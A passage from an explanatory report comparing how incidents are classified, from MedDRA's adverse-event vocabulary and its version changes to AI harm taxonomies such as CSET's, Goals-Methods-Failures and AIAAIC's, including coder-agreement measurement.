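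| Preferred term | COVID-19 | 25,592 |
| High level term | Coronavirus infections | 1,737 |
| High level group term | Viral infectious disorders | 337 |
| System organ class | Infections and infestations | 27 |

The coder chooses only the lowest level term, which determines the terms at the other four levels. Lowest level terms include synonyms, alternative spellings and more detailed versions of a preferred term, and each belongs to exactly one preferred term. Analysts often count preferred terms, but the preferred term "COVID-19" also covers patients who caught the disease for the first time, so anyone studying rebounds has to use the lowest level terms.

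A preferred term can belong to several classes, but only one is its primary class, so that summary tables count the term once. The primary class is usually the one for the part of the body where the illness appears, except that infections, tumors and congenital conditions have classes of their own. The class for vascular disorders contains 1,849 preferred terms but is primary for only 342, so a table of primary classes leaves most of them out of the vascular total. An AI incident database could do the same with the Baltimore case, using autonomy as the primary category for yearly totals and adding a second link for people searching for psychological harm.

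The choice of primary class depends partly on judgment. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012) describes an HIV trial in which researchers changed 23 percent of the primary classes to suit the trial's aims. MedDRA avoids disputes over severity by mostly leaving it out, so mild and severe nausea get the same term.

### Two releases a year

Any user can request a change through an online form, but companies may not add their own terms. Medical officers at MedDRA's maintenance organization and an international panel review each request, according to *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (2025) by O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, who work there. An ICH committee oversees the organization.

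The September release is "simple" and changes only preferred terms and lowest level terms. The March release can be "complex" and also change the groups above them. For September 2022, the maintainers approved 871 of 1,083 requests. For March 2026, according to the newsletter RegIntelHub (2026), they approved 1,042 of 1,380, added one high level term, and merged another. Even a simple release can move a preferred term to a different class, so totals for a class can change in September although the list of classes stays the same.

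Slides from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) describe a complex change to MedDRA. The vocabulary separated medication errors from other "product use issues", but reports often don't show which occurred. One term, "Drug administered to patient of inappropriate age", could describe a mistake, misuse or a doctor's deliberate decision to go beyond the approved use. It was grouped with product use issues, so anyone who counted errors by group would have missed it. The maintainers proposed a new arrangement and invited comments from July to September 2016, and most replies were favorable. Coders of AI incidents have a similar problem when a news story doesn't make clear whether a user meant to misuse the system.

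Each release comes with a report listing the changes, and users can compare any two versions with an online tool. They can also see approved changes week by week before the release. A separate report gives the reason for every decision, including rejections, so the maintainers should not have to argue the same case repeatedly.

Vague, outdated or misspelled terms stay in MedDRA with a "non-current" flag. Old reports that contain them remain searchable, and software can stop coders from choosing them for new reports. In September 2022, 9,304 terms had this flag, about 11 percent of the total.

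Twice a year was still too slow for COVID-19. The release of March 1, 2020 had no terms for the disease, and the maintainers issued a special update on April 19 with 68 new ones. They also created the group "Coronavirus infections", a change that would normally have waited until the next March. Frequent updates also mean that two organizations may be using different versions when they exchange reports. In *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007, last updated in March 2026), the Danish medicines regulator tells them to agree on a date to switch.

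### How regrouping can create or erase a signal

Regulators look for safety signals by comparing the share of one drug's reports that describe a kind of reaction with the same share for other drugs. They divide the first share by the second, and a common screening rule flags ratios of 2 or more. According to the blog epharmacovigilance, MedDRA added a class for product issues in 2016 and moved device terms there from the class for general disorders, which also covers complaints such as fatigue and fever. The invented figures below show how such a move could affect the ratio for a drug that comes in an unreliable injector pen.

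| Class | This drug (1,000 reports) | Other drugs (100,000 reports) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disorders, before the move | 300 | 11,000 | 2.7 |
| General disorders, after the move | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Product issues, after the move | 200 | 1,000 | 20 |

Before the move, the drug seems to cause an unusually high number of general disorders. Afterwards that signal is gone and there is a much stronger one for the pen, although nobody has sent in a new report. The new grouping is better here, since 200 of the 300 reports were about the pen. But an analyst who compared last year's table with this year's could conclude that the drug had become safer and the pen worse.

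Splitting a category can also hide a signal. Suppose that 24 of 400 patients taking a drug become unusually sleepy, compared with 10 of 400 taking a placebo. A difference that large would arise by chance in only about one or two of every 100 trials. If coders split the cases among "sedation", "somnolence" and "drowsiness", the counts might be 8 against 3, 8 against 3, and 8 against 4, none of them a statistically significant difference. CIOMS (2025), an international council that issues guidance on drug safety, uses these three words to explain why companies should group terms for the same phenomenon when they list a drug's side effects.

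MedDRA's detail made this problem worse. Schroll and colleagues report a comparison by Brown in which 315 terms from WHO's older list of drug reactions corresponded to 943 preferred terms in MedDRA. In another study, Brown and colleagues coded one trial in both MedDRA and an older American list. MedDRA terms were exact or acceptable matches for 90 percent of the original descriptions, compared with 62 percent for the older list, but coding the trial took 267 MedDRA terms instead of 169. The ten most common side effects also differed substantially between the two codings.

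Merging terms also has a drawback, because it can change whether a problem counts as new. Trials usually report only problems that are new or worse since treatment began. If a patient mentioned "headache" before treatment and "head pain" afterwards, an analyst who compares the original words will count a new problem, while one who compares preferred terms probably won't. Nilsson and colleagues identified at least 26 ways of deciding what counts as new, and the same test data yielded from two to seven adverse events depending on the method.

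MedDRA's maintainers offer ready-made searches that gather related terms from different classes, so analysts don't have to choose the terms by hand. The September 2022 release included 202 changes to the preferred terms in existing searches, so the same search could return a different number of cases after the update than before.

### Permanent meanings and meaningless codes

In *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998), James Cimino, a medical informatics researcher at Columbia University, lists a dozen requirements for medical vocabularies. One is that a concept's meaning must never change. Its name can change if the meaning stays the same, so "pacemaker" can become "implantable pacemaker" when a second type needs its own entry. But "non-A-non-B hepatitis" can't become "hepatitis C", because some patients who received the older diagnosis may have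 had something else, so the old concept has to stay in the vocabulary even if no doctor uses it again.

Each concept also needs a permanent identifier, and Cimino wants it to carry no meaning. Many classifications build the hierarchy into their codes, so that 1280 belongs under 1200, which belongs under 1000. Such codes are easy to read, but a decimal scheme has room for only ten entries at each level, and a concept can't belong to two groups at once or move without getting a new code. MedDRA's codes are plain eight-digit numbers, so its maintainers can move terms freely. ICD-11 uses both kinds of identifier. Its familiar codes show the chapter, such as the 5 in 5A21 for hypoglycemia, but each entry also has a web-style identifier that will never change, according to *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure*.

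Permanent identifiers make a regrouping much easier to correct for. Software can sort ten years of MedDRA reports into the newest groups without anyone rereading them, so an analyst can compare old and new reports using the same groups. By contrast, the American statisticians who compared ICD-9 with ICD-10 had to recode more than 1.8 million deaths. Software can't add detail that coders never recorded, though. "COVID-19 rebound" became a term in September 2022, and finding earlier cases would mean going back to what patients and doctors originally wrote. An AI incident database that keeps only its codes would have no original text to check.

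Cimino also asks maintainers to record each change and the reason for it. Good reasons include adding a concept, refining one or clearing up an ambiguity. Reusing an old code for a new concept is never acceptable, because a search would then mix unrelated cases. In SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary for patient records, retired concepts usually have a stated reason such as "outdated" rather than just a "non-current" flag, according to *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*.

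Cimino's most contentious requirement is that a vocabulary reject "not elsewhere classified" codes, because their meaning changes when a new code is added nearby. The ICD's residual categories have this problem. The objection does not apply to "not otherwise specified", the counterpart of the ICD's "unspecified".

Cimino is right about the shift, but the ICD could hardly work without its "other specified" categories. Mortality statistics have to place every death in exactly one category, and some deaths fit none of the named ones. Cimino was thinking mainly of patient records, where a doctor can choose a broad concept such as "pneumonia" and describe the details in words.

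MedDRA uses "not elsewhere classified" only in the names of groups, and coders never choose a group directly. When such a group changes, every report in it still has a specific term, so analysts can sort the reports again. A harm taxonomy with a few dozen categories can't avoid an "other" category that coders choose directly. Under Cimino's rule of permanent meaning, that category would need a new identifier, such as "other, 2026 version", each time a neighboring category changed. This would at least stop anyone from plotting "other" as a single trend.

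### How often coders choose different terms

Researchers have rarely tested whether coders use MedDRA consistently. Schroll and colleagues screened 520 publications and found only one study of agreement between coders. In that study, by Toneatti and colleagues, two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA independently coded 260 adverse events from a clinical trial. They chose different preferred terms for 32 events, or 12 percent. At a higher level of the hierarchy, they differed on only about 5 percent, so many of the mismatched terms were closely related.

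Toneatti and colleagues did not correct the 88 percent agreement for chance, but with thousands of terms available, two coders would seldom match by luck. The figure is far above the 56 percent that two German offices reached on three-character ICD-10 codes, though the tasks differ. A MedDRA coder translates a short description, while the German coders had to pick one cause of death from several. With a sample of 260 events, the 95 percent confidence interval for the disagreement rate is roughly 8 to 16 percent.

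Coders could also agree on a code that was wrong. A medical committee found that 8 percent of the codes were wrong in cases the coders had considered easy. When the project grew to 1,640 events, about 10 percent of the codes were inaccurate.

Updates changed classifications almost as much as differences between coders did. Toneatti and colleagues compared version 5.0 with version 6.1, which came three releases and about a year and a half later, and found that 38 of 436 lowest level terms (9 percent) had a new preferred term, a new class or both.

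A few miscoded cases can matter a great deal when the harm is serious. The published report of a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents called the drug "generally well tolerated". Patients taking it had an excess of "emotional lability", and the US Food and Drug Administration and independent experts later found that the investigators had used this term only for patients with suicidal tendencies. Other suicidal patients were coded under aggression or worsening depression. Schroll and colleagues think this miscoding was probably deliberate, but readers of the published tables could not have detected an honest mistake of the same kind either.

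ICH tries to prevent inconsistent coding mainly through a manual, which its experts update with every release. The manual was 45 pages long when Schroll and colleagues reviewed it, and they found no study of whether it improved agreement between coders. Under its rules, coders should record an intentional overdose as an overdose, and "cut her own wrist" as a self-inflicted laceration, unless the report says that the patient meant to die. This keeps coders from guessing at motives, but Schroll and colleagues object that it makes suicide attempts much harder to find. An analyst who knows about the rule could recover many of them by searching for overdoses and self-inflicted injuries together.

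Automatic coding relies on the same lists of synonyms. If a report contains the exact words of a lowest level term, software can assign the code without a coder. This removes one source of disagreement, because the same words always get the same code, but a wrong match will recur in every report that uses those words. Comparing two runs of the software would not reveal the error, so someone still has to check a sample of the codes against the original reports.

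## The AI Incident Database and the CSET harm taxonomy

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms and near harms involving AI, drawn mostly from news reports. It opened in November 2020, and by the end of April 2026 its numbered incidents had reached 1,470. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains it. The database was modeled on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalog that gives each known software flaw a single number so that everyone can refer to it. The database's editors leave the detailed classification of harms to outside groups, whereas WHO decides the ICD's categories itself. The most prominent harm taxonomy came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University.

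### What the database counts

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. If a company's AI initiative leaks employee data because of a problem with ordinary access controls, the event is out of scope, since AI was only the initiative's purpose and didn't cause the leak.

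An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. The database classifies hazards that have not yet led to an event, such as a newly discovered weakness in a type of model, as "issues" rather than incidents.

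One incident record can include many news reports, and a later lawsuit is normally added to the same record. But a disinformation campaign and a single deepfake from it can have separate records if it is useful to find each one separately. The incident count therefore doesn't exactly match the number of events. Atherton and McGregor also warn that merging duplicate names can change a company's total without any new incident, so researchers should note the date of the data they used. Their guide, which took effect in October 2026, expands the list of harmed interests to include privacy, environmental quality and the integrity of information. It applies to new records by default, so a later rise in privacy tags may partly reflect the new vocabulary.

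### Why it hosts several taxonomies

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three entries: CSET's harm taxonomy, one from MIT's AI Risk Repository, and a taxonomy of technical causes called Goals, Methods and Failures. Each taxonomy's contributors, not the database's editors, are responsible for it.

One argument for this arrangement is that people may need different information about the same incident. After a robotaxi crash, a transport regulator may want to know who was hurt, while an engineer may want to know why the software failed. Groups also disagree about what AI is, and a broad database lets each apply its own definition. If work on a taxonomy ends, the database still has the reports, so a new team can classify old incidents from the original text.

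The drawback is that each taxonomy covers only part of the database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by the database's editors and contributors, reports that 214 of more than 750 incidents had CSET codes and 188 had Goals, Methods and Failures codes. Nobody was required to code the rest. The incidents CSET coded were not a random sample, so its counts can't show how common a harm is in the whole database.

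### CSET's first taxonomy

CSET created its first taxonomy in 2021 and coded 100 incidents with it. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, the most frequent types were harm to social or political systems (19 incidents), psychological harm (18), harm to physical health or safety (17), harm to civil liberties (16) and financial harm (12). Coders also recorded details such as the developer, the economic sector, the system's autonomy and the severity of the harm.

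The severity scale ran from "negligible" to "critical" and combined actual harm with near harm. "Moderate" covered both people who were injured and people who nearly were, so a car that broke a cyclist's leg and a car that narrowly missed a cyclist could get the same grade. A separate question should have distinguished actual harm from near misses, but the answer was "unclear" for 44 of the 100 incidents, "harm caused" for 41 and "near miss" for 15.

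### What the second edition changed

For the second edition, Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, first wrote a general framework and then adapted it to the database. An AI harm has four required elements:

1. an entity, such as a person, company or place, that experienced
2. a harm event or harm issue, meaning harm that occurred or could reasonably occur, with
3. a direct link to the behavior of
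4. an AI system.

The 2017 crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi fails the third requirement because staff had not set the brakes after maintenance. A formula for estimating kidney function included a multiplier for race and underestimated the risk to Black patients, but it fails the fourth requirement because CSET's definition of AI excludes fixed equations.

Both cases are in the database, and its broader scope greatly changes some counts. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show totals for all the incidents that CSET coded and for those that met its definition of AI harm. Fourteen of 16 incidents in law enforcement met the definition, compared with six of 15 in education and 19 of 35 in arts and entertainment. Law enforcement and education therefore have almost the same number of coded incidents, but law enforcement has more than twice as many that met the definition.

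The second edition also separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is material, such as a broken arm or lost income, so a third party can verify it. Intangible harm, such as distress or a damaged reputation, usually can't be observed directly, although its effects may be. One incident can involve both. A Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused thousands of families, who fell into debt, a tangible harm. Immigrants suffered disproportionately, which is an intangible harm.

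Hoffmann and Frase made this distinction partly to improve reliability. Coders identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one hard case, an automatic camera at a Scottish soccer match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

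For tangible harm, coders also choose between an event, a near miss and an issue. If a self-driving car fails to detect a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. It is a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear, and an issue if the junction is empty. CSET did not ask coders to make this distinction for intangible harm because news reports rarely contain enough detail.

Separating tangible from intangible harm is a good idea because it keeps disagreement about distress from distorting the count of injuries. But the second edition recorded only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as misinformation, different treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these because they were frequent, relatively easy to judge and of interest to policymakers. They left out privacy and psychological harm,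 even though psychological harm had been the second most common type in the first edition. They also left severity for later work, so neither psychological harm nor severity can be tracked from one edition to the next. Ten of the 13 harm categories in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to code the database's reports, come from CSET's taxonomy, but MIT had to add psychological harm.

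### The Baltimore case under CSET's questions

CSET had stopped coding incidents by the time the weapons detector near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun. Applying its questions, which are on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, still shows where coders would be likely to agree or disagree about the case. The table gives plausible answers to the main questions.

| Question | Plausible answer | Room for disagreement |
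|---|---|---|
| Can the system act on physical objects? | No | Little, since a detector only informs people |
| Was it a test, or a study of data? | No | Little |
| Was the system in use? | Yes | Little |
| Did tangible harm occur? | No | Armed police make a near miss arguable |
| Did the incident involve AI? | Yes | Little |
| Is there a direct link to the harm? | Yes | People, not the detector, sent the police |
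| Is there an identifiable victim? | Yes, the student | Little |
| Did it violate rights? | Yes or maybe | Coders may disagree about whether the detention was justified |
| Did it involve different treatment based on a protected characteristic? | No or unsure | "Yes" requires clear evidence |
| How autonomous was the system? | It informed a human who decided | Nobody had to confirm the alert |

The coder then uses these answers to judge the overall level of tangible harm and, separately, whether an intangible harm occurred. If two coders reach different conclusions, anyone can find the question they answered differently, which would not be possible if they had each picked only a single harm category.

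The near-miss question is the hardest. CSET's definition requires that harm would have occurred if not for randomness, luck or an unusual intervention, so the coder has to imagine what the police might have done. The coder no longer has to choose between autonomy and psychological harm, because the second edition has no category for psychological harm. A coder who thinks the student's distress was the main harm could mention it only in the notes.

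### How CSET's coders worked

Two coders classified each incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed the codes, and the team checked a random selection before publication.

Before assessing harm, coders answer the codebook's eight screening questions about the setting, including whether the system could act on physical objects and whether the incident was only a test. Paeth and colleagues report that these questions and repeated revisions of the definitions and examples reduced but did not eliminate variation between coders. They attribute the remaining variation partly to coders' different cultural and personal experiences.

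They don't say by how much the variation fell. The AI Incident Database has separate pages for individual coders, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, but these pages give no kappa or other agreement figure. Anyone with two coders' original answers to the same incidents, from before the peer review, could calculate kappa for each question. They would also have to decide how to treat "maybe", which many of the questions allow as an answer, and might choose weighted kappa for that reason. Without agreement figures, the reported improvement is based on the team's own experience.

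According to its online repository (CSET, 2023, since updated), CSET developed and applied the taxonomy between June 2022 and June 2024, coded nearly 300 incidents, and has ended the work. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents. Neither source explains the difference, though some incidents may never have completed the review.

### Known and potential causes

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers causes instead of harms. Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* classifies incidents by what the system was for, how it worked and which technical failure led to the harm. News reports nearly always include the system's purpose, often its method and rarely the technical failure.

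In the main example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The system's goal, translation, is obvious from the report. The coder then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as gender bias in Google Translate, and uses them and expert knowledge to infer the likely methods and failures. Here the likely methods include a neural network, and the likely failures include limited training data, because Arabic has many dialects.

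Coders label each classification either "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", meaning more likely than usual. They attach the passage that supports it and explain their reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, 49 percent of the classifications were known and 51 percent were potential. Since the goals are nearly always known, the share of potential classifications was probably higher among the failure causes. A user who wants only firm evidence can leave out the potential classifications, much as the ICD's separate codes let users leave out suspected cases of COVID-19.

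Consulting earlier incidents probably makes coding more consistent, but it can also spread mistakes. If the first coder wrongly blames limited training data for a translation error, later coders who consult that incident may do the same. Pittaras and McGregor also planned to show new coders the labels that others had already assigned. This may well improve the final classification, but it would undermine a reliability test because the coders would no longer be working independently.

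When coders disagree about an incident, the incident itself is often opaque, but a badly written definition can produce the same disagreement. One way to find out which is responsible would be to give coders a few incidents with full technical reports. If they still disagreed, the definitions would be the more likely cause.

The taxonomy applies only to technical failures, so it is of little use for a deepfake scam in which the software did exactly what the scammer wanted.

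### Four difficulties for editors

Paeth and colleagues describe four problems that recur whichever taxonomy is used. A single incident can have more than one of them, as the Dutch welfare scandal does.

Nobody knows exactly when the discriminatory part of the Dutch system came into use. The end of the harm is also hard to date because many children went into foster care. Under the 2026 guide, editors use the date of the event or, for a continuing harm, the date when it first occurred. If neither is available, they can use the date of a lawsuit, a public report or, as a last resort, the article itself. This rule gives every incident a date, but an annual chart will show years of harm as a single point. The causes of long incidents are also harder to code because the system may have changed during that time.

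The same chatbot error can affect thousands of people, and the database doesn't always record repeated events separately. It has separate records for some Tesla crashes, but a single record for a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. Editors can record a repeat as a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system and similar causes and harms. This keeps the database manageable, but readers can infer little about the number of victims from a count of incidents.

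**Harm to society at large.** One record concerns a finding that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, though the effect on public debate could be serious. In 2024, the editors' policy was to include such cases. Under the 2026 guide, they should classify statistical patterns without identifiable events as issues, so a similar finding might not count as an incident today. A fall in the number of recorded societal harms could reflect this stricter wording.

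Outsiders rarely know which model was involved in an incident or how many people it affected. Companies know more, but they may have lost the logs or never kept them. Even complete records couldn't settle whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, because they only cover what did happen. Mandatory reporting would therefore fill only some of the gaps. Labels like "known" and "potential" at least make the remaining uncertainty visible.

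### The 2026 roundups

Since CSET stopped coding incidents, the database's own roundups have provided a rough picture of recent harms. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 109 incidents that editors added from February to April into 11 groups. The last column of the table gives the feature that seems to mainly define each group.

| Group | Incidents | Mainly defined by |
|---|---|---|
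| Scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media | 22 | Harm |
| Political misinformation and influence operations | 16 | Subject |
| Misuse of private data, identity, voice or likeness | 12 | Harm |
| Synthetic sexual abuse and harassment | 11 | Harm |
| Unreliable legal, policy and news documents | 10 | Setting |
| Chatbots and AI companions | 9 | Technology |
| Policing, public services and institutional decisions | 7 | Setting |
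| Vehicles, robots and clinical devices | 7 | Technology |
| AI agents and workflow software | 7 | Technology |
| Cybersecurity and malicious automation | 5 | Intent |
| Gambling and profiling | 3 | Setting |

These groups are useful to someone browsing for similar cases, and they reflect new developments quickly. For example, AI agents already have their own group. The groups work less well as harm categories. Atherton acknowledges that they overlap but lists each incident only once, according to what seems most important about it. A Florida woman was reportedly jailed over a text message that her former boyfriend had allegedly fabricated with AI, and her case is under unreliable documents. A Tennessee woman spent months in jail after a reported facial recognition error, and her case is under policing. Anyone counting wrongful detentions would have to search several groups.

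The totals also depend on where the editors looked. Atherton had been searching news from the Balkans and southeastern Europe for incidents the database missed. Nine of the 22 scams came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and most of those dated from 2023 or 2024. If the next search focuses on another region or kind of source, the number of scams could fall even if scammers are just as active.

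### Six mechanisms of harm

CSET still uses the database, but its later work is about how harm happens. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied the chains of events in more than 200 coded incidents and found six mechanisms. Three are intentional: developers design a system to do harm, users misuse a harmless one, or attackers compromise it. The other three are unintentional: the system fails, the people overseeing it fail to correct it, or a working system does harm because it doesn't suit its setting. Hoffmann's example of the last is a scheduling program at Starbucks that saved the company money but left workers with unpredictable hours and incomes.

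This covers much of what Goals, Methods and Failures leaves out, including deepfake scams. An incident can also have several mechanisms, whereas Jiao and colleagues allowed only one failure mode per incident.

The original incidents were not a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since 2023, so Hoffmann applied the mechanisms to 200 incidents drawn at random. AI failures contributed to 89 of them. In another 48, somebody had clearly intended harm, but it was impossible to tell whether they had misused an ordinary model or used one designed for harm, so Hoffmann reports these separately. The distinction matters for prevention because the user is responsible for misusing an ordinary model, while the developer is responsible for a model designed for harm.

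Hoffmann also found that most incidents were unintentional. This is partly because borderline cases counted as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. Companies rarely publish evidence of what they intended, so the opposite rule would have classified fewer incidents as unintentional. The random sample suggests that the six mechanisms fit a wide range of incidents, but Hoffmann reports no test of whether a second coder would assign the same ones.

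## The AIAAIC taxonomy and repeated test coding

AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, runs a public repository similar to the AI Incident Database. It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later opened to everyone, according to *AIAAIC Repository*, a page in the OECD's catalog of AI tools. CSET reported that agreement among its coders had improved but gave no figures. While writing their taxonomy, AIAAIC's volunteers coded the same incidents separately, measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, rewrote the definitions and repeated the process.

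### Why the volunteers replaced the old categories

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that the AIAAIC repository had become hard to manage under its old categories. It held more than 1,500 incidents and issues, based on an estimated 10,000 or more reports. Generative AI and emotion recognition were also bringing new kinds of harm.

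In June 2023 AIAAIC put out an open call, and more than 25 volunteers joined a working group. The group surveyed about 50 users of the repository (some of them its own members), compared existing taxonomies and drew on human rights charters for its first definitions. It then asked outside experts to comment on a draft. The group thought most existing taxonomies served policymakers and developers, and it wanted one that journalists, campaigners and ordinary people reporting a harm could also understand.

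### Nine harm types and 69 specific harms

The taxonomy has two levels. Each of the 69 specific harms has its own short definition and belongs to one of nine harm types.

| Harm type | Specific harms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | Identity theft, loss of copyright |
| Physical | 4 | Loss of life, property damage |
| Psychological | 11 | Addiction, harassment |
| Reputational | 2 | Defamation, loss of trust |
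| Financial and business | 7 | Lost earnings, monopoly |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 11 | Discrimination, loss of privacy |
| Societal and cultural | 15 | Job losses, stereotyping |
| Political and economic | 7 | Electoral interference, economic instability |
| Environmental | 8 | Carbon emissions, electronic waste |

Coders record as many harms as they find in an incident. They mark a harm as "actual" if public sources explicitly state that it occurred, and as "potential" if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely to occur. Near misses don't fit either label well. For example, if a self-driving car narrowly missed a cyclist last year, the event hurt nobody and won't hurt anyone now. CSET had a separate answer for near misses.

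In the Baltimore case, Jiao and colleagues chose autonomy because the student lost his liberty. AIAAIC's autonomy type mostly covers control over one's identity and creative work, and AIAAIC puts wrongful detention under human rights, as "loss of right to liberty and security". Counts for "autonomy" from two databases could therefore cover different harms. Jiao and colleagues put only two of their 1,331 incidents under human rights and civil liberties.

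Some of the definitions are narrower than the names suggest. "Self-harm" means seeking out or sharing hurtful content about oneself, so a teenager who cuts herself after talking to a chatbot would be coded as bodily injury. "Sexualisation" means sexual interest in a technology. A coder who relied on the ordinary meaning would use the label for fake nude images of a classmate, which the definition doesn't cover. The Korean nurses who misread "sentinel event" probably made the same kind of mistake.

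The AIAAIC taxonomy is supposed to cover only harms, not risks or causes. *Risks vs. Harms* (2025), by AIAAIC founder Charlie Pownall and contributor Maki Kanayama, criticizes other taxonomies for mixing these up, such as a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. But AIAAIC's own list has similar entries. For example, it defines electoral interference as generating false information that *can* mislead voters. By that definition, the fake Joe Biden robocall that told people in New Hampshire not to vote was an actual harm even if every recipient ignored it. Another coder might mark the harm as potential until there was evidence that somebody stayed home.

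### How the coding rounds worked

For each round, the group picked incidents from the repository, either at random or because they differed clearly from one another. Members coded them individually with a purpose-built tool that showed the definitions next to drop-down menus. The tool then computed alpha for each incident and drew a diagram of each coder's choices so that the group could see where they differed. Members discussed the differences and changed the definitions before the next round.

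The diagram is probably more useful than alpha for revising the taxonomy. If half the coders choose "addiction" and the other half "over-reliance", the group can see at once which two definitions to compare. These two need comparing because the definition of over-reliance lists addiction as one of its results.

The first nine rounds, from February to April 2024, produced more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. An annotation is a small unit, so this total makes the test look larger than it was. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 816 annotations made between March 14 and April 11, 2024, each recording a single harm, the group of people it affected, and whether it was actual or potential. The nine rounds averaged about 26 annotations per incident, which five coders would produce by listing about five harms each.

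The number of incidents matters more for measuring agreement, and 39 is few for a taxonomy with 69 specific harms. Vei and colleagues did not list 21 of the published taxonomy's 69 specific harms among those they found in their data, including all eight environmental ones. The group may have added some of these later, and others may never have come up. Either way, the four weeks that produced most of the annotations don't show whether coders can apply these 21 harms consistently.

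### What the missing alpha values leave unknown

Abercrombie and colleagues call alpha a "clear KPI" (key performance indicator) and expect its average to rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improves. But they publish no alpha values in the paper or its appendix. Vei and colleagues later described the data as "consensus-based", but readers can't tell from this how often the coders agreed before they reached a consensus.

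Without the values, nobody outside the group can tell whether agreement rose over the nine rounds, how high it was at the end, or which harms had the least agreement. Even a rise would be hard to interpret. With 39 incidents spread over nine rounds, each round had about four, so alpha could go up because one week's incidents were easier to code than the previous week's.

Readers would also need to know how the tool calculated alpha, which Abercrombie and colleagues don't explain. With one incident and one code from each coder, the observed and expected disagreement are the same, so alpha is 0 whenever the coders disagree. The tool would have to use another method to get a useful figure for a single incident, such as treating each harm on the list as a separate yes-or-no question.

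The choice can change alpha substantially. Suppose two coders read about a man who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot. Both record loss of life and anxiety. The first adds over-reliance and manipulation, while the second adds addiction and isolation. They disagree on four of the 69 specific harms, which gives an alpha of 0.47. But both coders have chosen only physical and psychological harm from the nine harm types, so alpha at that level is 1.

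Other groups have published agreement figures from similar rounds of test coding. In *HarmPot* (2024), three coders rated how much harm social media posts could do offline. Alpha was 0.25 in the first round, which covered about 500 posts. The team then merged overlapping categories, added new ones and clarified the guidelines, and alpha rose to 0.53 in the second round. Because the question was so subjective, the team decided not to push for more agreement and to release each coder's ratings separately. Publishing both figures lets readers see that agreement improved but that the coders still disagreed often.

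AIAAIC could probably still publish its own alpha values. The raw annotations record the coder, the incident and the time, which is enough to calculate alpha for each round. Outsiders have had access to less data. In July 2024, AIAAIC offered the repository's data on impacts only to its Premium members.

### A better codebook or a better-practiced group

If the group's alpha did rise from round to round, the definitions may have become clearer, but the coders had also written them and spent weeks discussing them, meeting at least every two weeks. They might have decided, for example, that a fake nude image counts as a loss of personality rights and not of privacy. If nobody wrote this down, the members would agree with each other, but a newcomer using the same codebook would not agree with them. The hospital pharmacists who met for a year to discuss their codes may also have learned to agree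 in this way.

Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the working group had yet tested the taxonomy. This is a serious gap for a taxonomy meant for the general public, since people reporting a harm will not have attended the group's meetings.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) hints at how large the difference might be. It presents a taxonomy of AI security incidents and tests how consistently its authors apply it. Two of them coded 16 incidents, the team revised the questions, and three of them coded five more. Their agreement index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. Language models, which had taken no part in the discussions, agreed with the human coders at only about 0.55. The models may just be worse coders, but an unwritten understanding among the authors could also explain the gap.

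A test with new coders and unseen incidents can distinguish between the two explanations. The organizers would recruit people who have never met the group and randomly give half of them the first version of the codebook and half the latest. These recruits and the working group, which would use the latest version, would all code the same incidents, drawn at random from those the group has never discussed. The alphas in this table are invented.

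| Coders | First codebook | Latest codebook |
|---|---|---|
| New coders | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Working group | – | 0.70 |

Here, rewriting the definitions raised agreement by 0.09 among people who had only the text. The working group's agreement was 0.18 higher than that of new coders using the same codebook, so that difference must come from something other than the codebook. The top right cell is the best estimate of how the taxonomy would perform in public use. The bottom left cell is empty because the group can't forget the later definitions and go back to the first ones.

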